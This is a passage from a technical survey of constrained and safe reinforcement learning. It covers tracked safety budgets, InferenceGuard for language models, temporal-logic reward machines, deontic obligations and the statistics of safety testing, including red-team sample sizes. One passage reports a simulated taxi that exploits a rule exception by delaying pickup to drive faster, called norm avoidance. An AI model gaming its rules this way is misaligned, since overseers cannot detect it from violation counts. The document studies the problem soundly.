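Sootla and colleagues compared the encodings on a simulated double pendulum, two rods linked end to end that a controller tries to balance. A safety cost applies whenever the lower rod leans between −25 and 75 degrees from upright, and is highest at 25 degrees. Keeping the rod exactly upright adds 0.5 per step, or 100 over a full run of 200 steps. The allowance was 40, so the controller had to give up some balancing to stay within it.

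Each method was trained five times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. A standard method with a multiplier and the rival constrained method both met the limit of 40 on average, but their costs varied widely from run to run. These policies put balancing first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Some runs resembled those of a policy trained without a constraint. Because the pendulum moves deterministically, the spread came from differences in the starting position. The method with the tracked allowance performed best overall.

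The contrast was sharper in a Safety Gym task where a simulated robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a hazard, with a cost allowance of 20. During training, the multiplier method had a mean cost of 19.2, just within the allowance, but at least a tenth of its runs had costs of 52 or more. With the tracked allowance, at least 99% of runs had no cost. A few still did, which brought the mean to 0.19, and some tested runs exceeded the allowance. The average return was slightly lower with the tracked allowance, at 2.77 compared with 2.96 for the multiplier method.

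The pendulum experiments also tested six values of n:

| n | Mean task cost | Mean safety cost | Safety cost at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | −71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | −79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | −83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | −78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | −76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

The value n = 1,000 did best on the task because it had the lowest task cost. For every value of n, including zero, at least 95% of runs stayed below 40. Even n = 0 is a penalty here, because a run that is going well accumulates negative task costs only until the allowance runs out.

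The differences were in the remaining runs. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers in safety cost, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers in both safety and task cost. Sootla and colleagues suspect numerical problems, since the task cost of an ordinary step is between zero and one, far below these values of n. In theory n should go to infinity, but training worked best at moderate values. Raising n to cover ever smaller risks may therefore reduce safety by making learning worse.

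### Memory and objective

In the same set of experiments, Sootla and colleagues removed the two parts of their method one at a time. Without the change to the objective, the policy still had the extra variable showing the remaining allowance, but it behaved much like one trained with no constraint. Without the variable, the policy was still penalised for exceeding the allowance but had no information about how close it was to doing so. It acted cautiously, left part of the allowance unused and did considerably worse at balancing. On a simpler pendulum that always started near the same position, removing the variable did little harm, because the remaining allowance at a given step was similar in every run.

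In these results, the extra variable supplies memory, and the objective or constraint placed on it determines which reading applies. Some of the same researchers make this choice explicit in a follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022). They use the same variable z and require some statistic of its final value to be at least zero. They call the statistic a design choice, which can be the mean, a tail average or the probability that z is at least zero. They study two versions, a limit on the mean and a limit that holds with probability one.

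Suppose a farmer is allowed ten points of shortfall, with no discounting. Planting B every year fails the almost-sure version of the threshold, since two bad years are possible, but passes a 95% version, because the probability of two or more bad years is only about 0.1%. Suppose instead that a lottery selects C for the whole decade one time in ten and A otherwise. The mean shortfall is nine points, so the lottery passes the expected version. But it exceeds the allowance in 9.7% of decades, so it fails both the almost-sure and 95% versions. The variable z records the same thing in every case.

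Memory is useful under all of these readings. In an example from the follow-up, two safe routes for a robot cross each other, and each passes through a hazard for a while. The right move at the crossing depends on which route the robot came by, because switching routes could double its time in the hazard. A policy based only on the robot's position can't take this into account. In a test with a limit on mean cost, a standard multiplier method had trouble settling on a policy. With z added, the same method had almost no violations of that limit, though it still controlled only the mean.

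The follow-up method, Simmer, also changes the allowance, d, during training. It starts with a small d and raises it gradually, for example from 10 to 25, which reduced violations while the policy was still learning. The schedule does not change the final standard.

Later work also combines this kind of memory with different standards. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists uses of a tracked budget for almost-sure limits, limits on expected cost, and McMahan and Zhu's limits at every step. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), on learning from recorded data, uses the same update with division by γ, then marks which pairs of state and remaining budget are feasible. For example, if the villagers may go hungry for one year, two units in the village's food store may be acceptable before they have used that allowance and unacceptable afterwards.

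### From simulated robots to language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) applies the tracked allowance to text. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and each action adds a token, a small piece of text. A separate model assigns a safety cost to the partial response, and z records how much of the allowance is left. The method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and only selects which of the model's continuations to keep.

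Their theorem on almost-sure safety is close to the one for Sauté RL and uses the same argument. It assumes that costs are never negative, that the cost of using up the allowance is infinite, and that an optimal policy with a finite cost exists. They also explain "almost surely" as a probability approaching one, but the usual definition is a probability equal to one, which is also what the proof concludes.

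The tested program differs from the one in the theorem in that it uses a finite n and a limited search. In the main setting, the model proposes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, and the program keeps the best quarter and repeats the process. A small network, the critic, predicts whether a partial response will be within the allowance when finished. If the program finds no acceptable continuation, it tries once more and then carries on with what it has. The model might never propose a safe response even if one exists, or the critic might misjudge a partial response.

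Ji and colleagues measured the share of responses to test prompts that had a total cost within an allowance of 10. For Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, the share rose from 29.47% to 91.04%. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, it rose from 75.89% to 100%. About nine in a hundred of the Alpaca responses still exceeded the allowance, so the tested system did not meet the almost-sure standard on that model. The Beaver result is compatible with the standard, although no finite number of responses within the allowance can prove that the probability is one.

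The comparison with other methods again shows that a better average harm score can accompany a smaller share of responses within the allowance. One alternative generated 500 responses with Alpaca and chose among them by a weighted sum of task cost and harm. Its average harm score was −1.44, better than InferenceGuard's −1.01, but only 54% of its responses were within the allowance. Ji and colleagues call this a Lagrangian method, but they set the weight by hand, at 10 in this case, so it is a fixed penalty rather than a multiplier adjusted to meet a limit. Choosing among 500 complete responses with the tracked allowance raised the share to 66%. The rest of the gain, to InferenceGuard's 91%, came from searching during the writing and from the critic, so the measured safety depends on the search as well as the encoding. InferenceGuard took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca, compared with 1.1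 seconds for the model alone.

Negative averages also raise a question about the first assumption. If a token's safety cost can be negative, harmless text can restore an allowance that harmful text has used up, and meeting the limit at the end no longer implies meeting it throughout. Replacing negative scores with zero, as Peng and colleagues do, would remove this problem. A zero allowance (d = 0) would need another change, because InferenceGuard applies the penalty when z is zero or negative, so every response would fail before the first token.

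The assumption that a policy with a finite cost exists is easier to satisfy for a chatbot than for a farmer who depends on the weather. If the chatbot can always give a fixed refusal whose cost is within the allowance, then always refusing is safe with probability one, according to that cost model. The refusal plays the same role as the village's guaranteed import. A program could fall back on it whenever the search fails, though this would leave some harmless questions unanswered.

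## What temporal logic and reward machines optimise

A designer can also state the floor in a formal language and let a program derive the rewards from it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from 1977 and describes how a system should behave over time. Its formulas combine basic facts using "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The farmer's floor is the formula "always W ≥ 50". Operators can be nested, so "always eventually W ≥ 50" means that welfare recovers after every drop.

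*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written rewards mix up two problems: what an agent should achieve and what feedback will help it learn. To train a warehouse robot with rewards, a designer has to decide how many points the robot loses for a collision and gains for a delivery. A formula can simply require the robot to reach its target eventually and always avoid obstacles.

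### The floor as an automaton

To check the farmer's formula against a run, a program only has to track whether welfare has ever been below 50. It can do this with an automaton, a simple device that changes state as it reads the run. The automaton for the floor has two states. It starts in the good state, moves to the trap state at the first violation and stays there for ever. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton never enters the trap state.

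The program then forms the product of the automaton and the decision process by pairing their states. The farmer's process has only one state, so the product has two, "no bad year so far" and "at least one bad year". The product keeps the crops' yields and probabilities the same and only adds memory, which allows a policy such as planting B until the first bad year and C afterwards.

A temporal logic formula is true or false of a single run. "Always W ≥ 50" is true of 95.1% of the decades that crop B produces, but it is neither true nor false of the policy "plant B". The formula contains no probability, so the designer still has to choose whether to require satisfaction with probability one, require it with some lower probability, or make it as likely as possible.

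### Maximising the probability of satisfaction

Researchers who train agents on logical formulas usually maximise the probability of satisfying them. Jothimurugan and colleagues define the learning problem with this objective, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a doctoral thesis, uses it too. The objective selects an almost-sure policy where one exists and the least risky policy otherwise, as does the earlier fallback for the almost-sure reading, so it needs no tolerance δ.

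The farmer will plant A under this objective, and would still plant A if B failed only once in a billion years and yielded 1,000 in every other year. The objective gives no value to welfare above the floor, so the farmer would be indifferent between A, which always gives 52, and a crop that always gave 80.

As under the high-probability reading, neither the depth of a violation nor anything after the first violation matters. If A is excluded and the run is endless, B and C tie with zero probability of avoiding failure forever, although B lasts 200 years on average before its first failure and C about three.

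### Putting the probability into the formula

Another language, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), lets a formula include a bound on a probability. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to constrain learning agents. Once the policy is fixed, a PCTL formula is true or false of the situation the agent is in, not of a single run. Three versions of the farmer's floor are:

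- P≥1 [always W ≥ 50], the almost-sure reading
- P≥0.95 [W ≥ 50 throughout the next ten years], the high-probability reading
- P≥1 [always P≥0.995 [W ≥ 50 next year]], a cap of 0.5% on the risk in each year, whatever has happened so far

The last version puts one bound inside another, which LTL cannot do. It rules out the plan to plant C after a wet spring. But none of the operators that Makarova and Abbas describe averages welfare, so a designer would need a different language to express "mean welfare at least 50".

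Programs called model checkers can test whether a policy meets a PCTL formula. A designer can also enforce the formula with a shield. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) used a shield while agents explored 24 randomly generated grid worlds. The agents had to avoid coins with a probability above 0.75, although each coin was worth five points. Some agents learned only from the points while the shield was in place. Without the shield, these agents would have avoided the coins with a probability below 0.2 on average. A shield can therefore enforce the high-probability reading even when the underlying policy has not learned to meet it.

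### What discounting does to "always"

Most learning programs maximise a discounted sum of rewards, so researchers often translate the formula into rewards. They usually do this with a reward machine, a finite-state device that follows the run and lets the reward depend on its own state as well as the environment's. The simplest reward machine for the floor uses the automaton's two states, and gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the good state and 0 for each step that begins in the trap.

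Suppose policy P is certain to violate the floor at step 100, while policy Q violates it at step 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never does. The formula "always W ≥ 50" holds with probability 0 under P and 0.6 under Q.

With a discount factor γ, an endless run without violations earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying returns by 1 − γ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A run whose first violation comes at step T then has a return of 1 − γᵀ, so P's return is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰. Q's return is 1 with probability 0.6 and 1 − γ with probability 0.4, an average of 1 − 0.4γ.

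| Discount factor | Return of P | Return of Q | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.64 | P |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.60 | P |
| 0.995 | 0.39 | 0.60 | Q |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Q |

P never satisfies the formula, but it has the higher return whenever γ is below about 0.991, because discounting implies a random horizon. If the process had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step, the return would be the probability that it ended before the first violation or in the same step. At γ = 0.9, such a process lasts ten steps on average and almost never reaches step 100. At γ = 0.995, it lasts 200 steps on average. So the discounted machine optimises a version of the high-probability reading, but over a horizon that the designer may have chosen only to make learning easier.

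### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

A discount factor close enough to one ranks P and Q correctly, but the same factor would fail if P's violation came late enough. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. For endless runs, no discounted reward machine written without knowing the transition probabilities can guarantee that its best policies maximise the probability of satisfaction. Nor can any other discounted reward written that way, even one that depends on the whole history. The paper proves this for "eventually reach the goal" and notes that the proof adapts to safety.

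For a floor, the argument can use two fields. The north field either fails in the first year or never fails. The south field has the same risk of failure every year. Suppose first that the north field is certain to fail and the south field has no risk. Only the south field meets the floor, so a faithful reward must give it a strictly higher return.

Now suppose that the north field has a tiny chance of never failing and the south field has a tiny risk of failing each year. Small changes in probability change discounted returns only slightly, so the south field still has the higher return. But over an endless run the south field is now certain to fail, so its probability of satisfying the formula has dropped from one to zero. The north field's probability is above zero, which makes it the better field under the formula, so the reward ranks the two wrongly.

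*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) reports that the impossibility extends to translations that only preserve near-optimal policies. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that a suitable discount factor exists for each process, but it depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The same was true of fixed penalties.

It is less clear that the farmer should want the faithful answer. Suppose the north field fails in the first year with probability 99.9%, and the south field fails once in a billion years on average. Maximising the probability of never having a violation means choosing the north field, because the south field will eventually fail. Hardly anyone would choose that way, so the endless "always" is as much at fault here as discounting. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) changes the logic instead of the rewards,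 giving distant events less weight in the formula. A discounted reward can then represent the formula, but a late violation counts less than an early one.

A finite horizon removes the difficulty. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a reward given after H steps, which is 1 if the run has satisfied the formula and 0 if it hasn't. The average reward then equals the probability of satisfaction. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such final rewards for several agents, each with its own formula. With a fixed horizon, discounting doesn't change how policies rank, because it shrinks every policy's reward by the same factor.

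Because the learner gets feedback only once per run, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, and these can change the objective again. If the two-state machine gives a reward of 1 per step over 150 steps without discounting, P's expected return is 100 and Q's is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 1 = 90.4. P again has the higher return although it is certain to fail, because expected return now measures how long the floor holds before the first violation.

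### Long-run averages and memory

For endless runs, the same two-state machine becomes faithful if the program maximises the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted sum. A run without violations earns 1 per step for ever, while a run with a violation eventually stops earning, so its long-run average is zero however late the violation comes. P therefore scores 0 and Q scores 0.6, which are their probabilities of satisfaction. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for every "always" and "eventually" condition of this simple kind.

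The trap state is essential because a machine without memory could only give a reward of 1 for each year above the floor and 0 for each year below it. A village that starved in its first year and never again would have a long-run average of 1, the same as a village that never starved. The program would maximise the share of years above the floor, which is an expectation reading.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that rewards can need memory, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step, the car can stay at home or drive to the station, from which it returns. One policy visits the station once and then stays at home forever, and another never leaves home. If rewards depend only on the current move, both policies' long-run average equals the reward for staying at home, because a single trip does not affect an average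 over infinitely many steps. No such rewards can make the correct policy score higher, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A reward machine solves this by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is exactly one.

The paper's main result is that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula. Alur and colleagues had left this question open after showing that, for some formulas, no machine works if its only input is whether the basic facts in the formula are true. "Always eventually W ≥ 50" is one such formula. A run may satisfy it even if years with W ≥ 50 become ever rarer, and a machine with only that input can't reliably rank this run above one where W eventually falls below 50 and stays there.

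The new machine also reads the states and actions of the process. It searches for regions of the product in which the agent can stay for ever while satisfying the formula, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a fixed plan for staying in one. The possible transitions aren't known in advance, so the machine records each one it encounters and revises the regions. For every policy, the average reward is at most the probability of satisfaction, and some policy earns an average reward at least as high as that probability. The best attainable average reward therefore equals the best attainable probability of satisfaction, and a policy that maximises the first also maximises the second. However, the number of machine states can grow exponentially.

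The paper's program learns such a policy by solving a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round k. If it solved each problem exactly, it would rank P and Q correctly from round 109 onwards. If P's violation came at step 10,000 instead of step 100, this would take about a hundred times as many rounds. With probability one, the program eventually settles on optimal policies, but it can't detect when this has happened. Alur and colleagues prove that this limitation is unavoidable for endless "always" formulas, because no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps fixed in advance.

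### Formulas that measure a margin

Signal temporal logic extends LTL with numerical quantities and time limits, so it can express requirements such as "after any year below 50, welfare is above 60 within two years". It also gives each run a robustness score, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. For "always W ≥ 50", the score is the lowest welfare in the run minus 50.

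Several researchers have used this score as a reward. The agent then maximises the mean of the lowest year, which is another expectation reading. Expected robustness is 2 for crop A, 18.5 for crop B and 22.5 for the linked variety of C, whose ten harvests all succeed or all fail, so the agent would choose the linked variety. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, reject expected robustness as an objective because it can favour policies that do very well on a few runs and violate the formula on many others.

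Their own reward machine is meant to maximise the probability of satisfaction. At every step on which its automaton is in an accepting state, it gives a small reward r and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r, so a run that stays in accepting states for ever has a return of exactly 1. They also treat each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a value just above a threshold receives less reward than one well above it.

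For complicated formulas, the agent may have to guess for the automaton, for example whether a system has settled down for good. A wrong guess can reduce the reward even on a run that satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore claim only that the expected return is, in general, a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction. The policy with the highest expected return need not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula, but a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies it with probability 1.

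The lower bound also requires r to be small enough for the process. Their worked example sets r to 0.1, which for the farmer's floor, leaving out measurement uncertainty, gives the two-state machine with a discount factor of 0.9. Policy P then has a return of 0.99997 but no chance of satisfying the formula. A return close to 1 therefore guarantees little by itself, although a return of exactly 1 rules out violations for any r.

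Bozkurt and colleagues compared agents trained with their method to agents that learn from robustness scores, on tasks such as visiting two regions in order while staying within safe limits. They report that their agents learned faster and satisfied long specifications more often.

### Obligations with a probability attached

Some researchers use these tools to make agents follow ethical and social norms. In the main example of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds, and each move has a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The drone gains 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point elsewhere. The policy with the highest expected utility, 142, almost always takes the drone over a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

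This is the high-probability reading, with a tolerance of 25%. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call ethical obligations non-negotiable, but they attach a probability because the wind could make an absolute obligation impossible to meet. The best attainable probability in this example is 0.998. They think the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that those affected are willing to accept. Makarova and Abbas concede that such numbers can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is acceptable.

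Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared several ways of adjusting the policy. With equal weight on utility and the obligation, the drone avoided the playground with a probability close to 1, and expected utility was slightly below 110. They then had the program improve utility whenever the probability was above 0.75 and improve the probability whenever it was below. The probability settled around 0.75 and utility rose to almost 120, so the drone gained about ten points by increasing its risk of crossing the playground from almost zero to about a quarter. The program used the permitted risk to gain utility, as the farmer did with the lottery between A and C.

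Their formalism is a deontic logic, a logic of what ought to be the case, in which an agent ought to ensure whatever all its optimal strategies ensure. The drone's reward alone therefore does not oblige it to avoid the playground, since the optimal route passes overhead. Makarova and Abbas attribute the added obligation to a second, implicit utility, separate from the mission reward. The designer never has to write this utility down, because the formula already describes the behaviour it would favour.

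Deontic logic can also express what an agent should do after a failure, through contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only once another obligation is broken. For example, if a medicine cabinet ought to be full but isn't, the agent ought to order supplies next. "Always W ≥ 50" gives no guidance after the first bad year, but a designer could add an obligation to bring welfare back above 50 in the following year. The farmer would then have a reason not to plant C for the rest of the decade.

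Makarova and Abbas search for the policy with the highest utility among those that meet a PCTL bound. Starting from a policy that meets it, their program goes through the states one by one and switches to a better action only if the probability of satisfaction from that state stays high enough. This gives some protection against a plan that is safe on average but reckless in an unlikely situation. But the program allows every action in states where satisfaction has become impossible. The policies don't randomise, so the farmer couldn't choose between A and C by lottery.

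The program finds a policy that no single change can improve, but a better one may exist. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. The basic program stopped at an inferior policy. With random exploration, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 attempts, depending on how much it explored. An inferior policy of this kind has lower utility but still meets the probability bound.

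### Compliance before reward

An agent can also rank compliance above reward instead of setting a probability. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on an agent by Neufeld that learns the expected number of violations and the expected reward for every action. Alcaraz's version chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. A separate component decides what counts as a violation by weighing the arguments of several parties, such as a taxi company and the police.

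Alcaraz prefers this ranking to a penalty because, under a penalty, an agent with unlimited rewards could always find a violation worthwhile. With a floor of 50, the farmer would plant A however much B's yield rose. The ranking agrees with the almost-sure reading whenever some policy can meet the floor with certainty, since violations that average zero have probability zero. Otherwise it minimises the expected number of violations, which need not maximise the probability of a run without any. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations in tasks that end, so that distant but inevitable ones keep their full weight.

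The count does not measure how far each violation falls below the threshold, and the second step can make this worse. If A is unavailable, B and D tie on expected violations, so the agent compares rewards and plants D, despite its rare years at −1,000. It does so without ever putting reward before compliance. Measuring violations by their shortfall would prevent this choice.

Two variants of the agent relax the ranking. Neufeld's uses an expectation constraint, which sets a maximum for the expected number of violations. The agent chooses the action with the highest reward within that limit, or the one with the fewest violations if no action qualifies. Alcaraz's variant accepts any action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest available, where δ is a number of violations, not a probability. In one example, an action with no expected violations earns 10 points and an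 action with 0.2 expected violations earns 15. With a margin of 0.3, the agent chooses the second action.

The margin applies to each decision separately, so the violations can add up. Planting C instead of A adds 0.3 expected violations a year. With a margin of 0.3, the farmer could plant C every year and have three bad years per decade on average. A designer who wants to limit the total has to track how much of the margin the agent has already used.

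In Alcaraz's tests, a simulated taxi learned to pick up a passenger and reach its destination without breaking traffic rules. In one version, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board. The taxi waited until evening to pick up the passenger, because an exception to the speed limit then allowed it to drive faster. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The taxi committed no violations, so this avoidance cannot be detected from its expected number of violations or its probability of compliance.

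## What testing can show about each reading

Testing a policy means running it many times and recording what happens. If each run independently has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which limits what tests can show under each reading.

### Probability one

No number of clean tests can establish that the threshold is satisfied almost surely. If each independent test has probability p of a violation, the probability that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is positive for any p below one. A single violation, however, is enough to reject almost-sure satisfaction.

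Only an argument from a model of what can happen, such as the safe-set algorithm, can establish probability one. Tests can check the model, but they are weak evidence that something never happens. If one in a million of the village's emergency imports failed to arrive, there would still be a 0.9995 probability that 500 orders all arrived. The villagers could hardly tell from those orders whether imports can fail, yet the algorithm keeps all ten reserve levels if they never fail and none if they sometimes do.

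### From clean runs to a tolerance

Under the high-probability reading, the tester needs an upper limit on p. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which n clean runs would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 500 clean runs, the limit is 0.6%. For a tolerance of one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean runs. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

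Each trial has to cover the whole horizon, so a farmer with a 5% tolerance per decade needs 59 decades without a violation. Crop B, with a true risk of 4.9%, meets the tolerance but has only a 5% chance of passing this test. A crop with half the permitted risk passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. The farmer could allow some violations and test for longer, but it would take roughly 100,000 decades to have an even chance of showing that B's risk is below 5%. A policy therefore has to be much safer than the tolerance before a test of reasonable size can confirm that it complies.

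Unsafe policies can also pass tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests that try to provoke harmful responses from language models. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. At one in ten thousand, the chance is 95%. On the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, the chances are 12% and 81%. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough to detect harms that occur about 1% of the time, but far too small to detect rare catastrophic ones.

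These figures assume independent trials. Kaur points out that test designers often write many prompts from one template, so a model tends to pass or fail them together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Suppose 500 farms lie in valleys of 25 farms each, with a correlation of 0.1 because neighbours share the weather. They then count as about 147 independent farms, and the limit rises from 0.6% to about 2%. (Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.)

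The formula also holds only if the tester chose n in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops when the record looks good has many chances to pass an unsafe policy. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler. In a simple version for the farmer, the gambler starts with 1 unit, and the money grows by 5% after each clean decade and shrinks to a twentieth of its value after any other decade. If the true risk is 5% or more, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The farmer can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20, which takes at least 62 clean decades instead of 59.

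Li and colleagues apply the method to the probability that the next run contains a kind of failure testers have not seen, since developers can often fix the kinds they know about. In a trial on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the upper limit on this probability below 10%. When a cheap, fallible judge labelled most sessions, the tester had to check only 896 labels, but needed 8,943 sessions.

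For very small tolerances, testing alone is rarely practical. To show a rate of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one aircraft would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure, which would take over 300,000 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines tests with proof. If a proof rules out failure on every input to a program except those in a region with probability w, the program's total risk is w times the risk within that region. When w is one in a million, about 3,000 failure-free runs on inputs from the region are enough to show that the total risk is at most one in a billion.

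Another option is to add a second safeguard and multiply the two failure probabilities, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. *R-BED* notes that otherwise the chance of both failing can be as high as the smaller of the two probabilities. If the village's harvest and its import ship each fail once in a thousand years, but the same storm causes both failures, they may also fail together once in a thousand years.

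### A rare loss and the mean

Suppose a policy loses 1,000,000 points of welfare with probability 0.01% per run and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 100 points per run, but a test of 500 runs cannot produce an average near 100. With probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.95, the loss never occurs in the test and the average is zero. If it occurs once, the average is 2,000, which is twenty times the expected loss.

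The same 500 clean runs would be good evidence for the high-probability reading with a tolerance of 1%, because that reading ignores the size of the loss. For the expectation reading, the tester must also know how large a loss can be. If no loss can exceed 1,000,000, the 0.6% limit on the probability of a loss means that the mean loss is at most about 6,000. Lowering the limit on the mean loss to 100 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If losses have no known maximum, no number of clean runs can limit the mean loss, because a rarer and larger loss could raise it by any amount.

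An average is much easier to test when the quantity being averaged has a narrow range. For a harm score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit only 0.02 above the average of 4,000 independent scores. Student's t-test instead estimates the spread from the sample and assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. If 500 runs produce no loss, the estimated spread is zero, so the upper limit on the mean loss is also zero. In the example above, this limit would fall below the true mean about 95% of the time, when a 95% limit should do so at most 5% of the time.

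### Probability over runs and confidence over data

A farmer who has observed 59 clean decades can report with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5% per decade. The 5% is a limit on the risk of planting the crop. The 95% confidence comes from the test, since fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean if the risk were above 5%.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) includes both numbers in the requirement. A policy must keep the whole run safe with at least a stated probability, and the tester must have at least a stated confidence that it does. Confidence here is a degree of belief, and the tester starts by treating every level of risk as equally plausible. After 59 clean decades, the tester is 95.4% confident that the risk is at most 5%. A tester who started out more suspicious of the crop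 would need more runs to reach the same confidence.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls a learning algorithm Seldonian if it has a probability of at least 1 − δ, over the possible data sets, of returning an acceptable solution. Thomas et al. (2019) explain that the designer's goal is an algorithm with certain properties, whereas machine learning usually aims for a solution with certain properties. The user defines which solutions are acceptable, so δ alone is not enough to tell how often a run falls below the ethical threshold.

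Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use this approach to train language models. They train a candidate model on one part of the data and use the rest to calculate an upper limit on its mean harm score, usually with a t-test. The program returns the model if this limit is low enough and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

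With δ = 0.1, the program has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose mean harm score is too high. This is an expectation reading with a confidence level, and it does not mean that 90% of responses are harmless. A model can pass even when nearly half its responses are unsafe, like the starting model in Peng and colleagues' experiment. In 30 trials, Chittepu and colleagues found no unsafe model among those returned. If the trials were independent, this would limit the failure rate to 9.5%, just below δ. But they resampled the data for each trial, so the trials were probably not fully independent.

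The probability that a returned model is unsafe can be higher than δ, because δ limits only the probability that the program returns an unsafe model. If δ is 0.1 and every candidate is unsafe, the program may return up to one in ten of them, and every model it returns is unsafe. In that case, a developer who keeps trying with new data until a model passes will eventually get an unsafe one.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar guarantee for an agent that does not know how its environment works. The agent draws many plausible models of the environment and chooses a policy whose expected cost is low enough in all of them. With enough draws, at least one model is probably close to the truth. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected total cost stays within the limit d at every stage of learning. For δ = 0.025,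 this gives 95% confidence that the average total cost stays within the limit. If the limit were three violations per decade, the guarantee would hold even for crop C, which almost never gets through a decade without a violation. Vignola and colleagues leave constraints on individual states to future work.

By contrast, Mestres and colleagues can apply their confidence level to a chance constraint. Their theorem gives a separate probability that training stays close to this constraint. That probability falls with each update to the policy, because each update uses a new sample of runs. If each update has a 0.1% chance of a misleading sample, the probability after 50 updates is 95%.

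Conformal methods, which calibrate a policy on past data, usually average over the data as well. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its guarantee, which bounds the expected loss, with the Seldonian one. Suppose a method returns a perfectly safe policy for nine data sets in ten, and for the tenth a policy that violates the constraint in half its runs. The overall chance of a violation is 5%, so the method meets an average limit of 5%, but it fails a Seldonian requirement to return, with 95% confidence, a policy with a risk of at most 5%.

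The Seldonian form can also permit more risk than its tolerance. With a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 90%, up to one data set in ten may lead to a policy that always fails. Before anyone collects the data, the chance that a future run breaks the floor could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. A user who wants this overall chance to be below 5% has to lower the tolerance and raise the confidence.

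### When use differs from the tests

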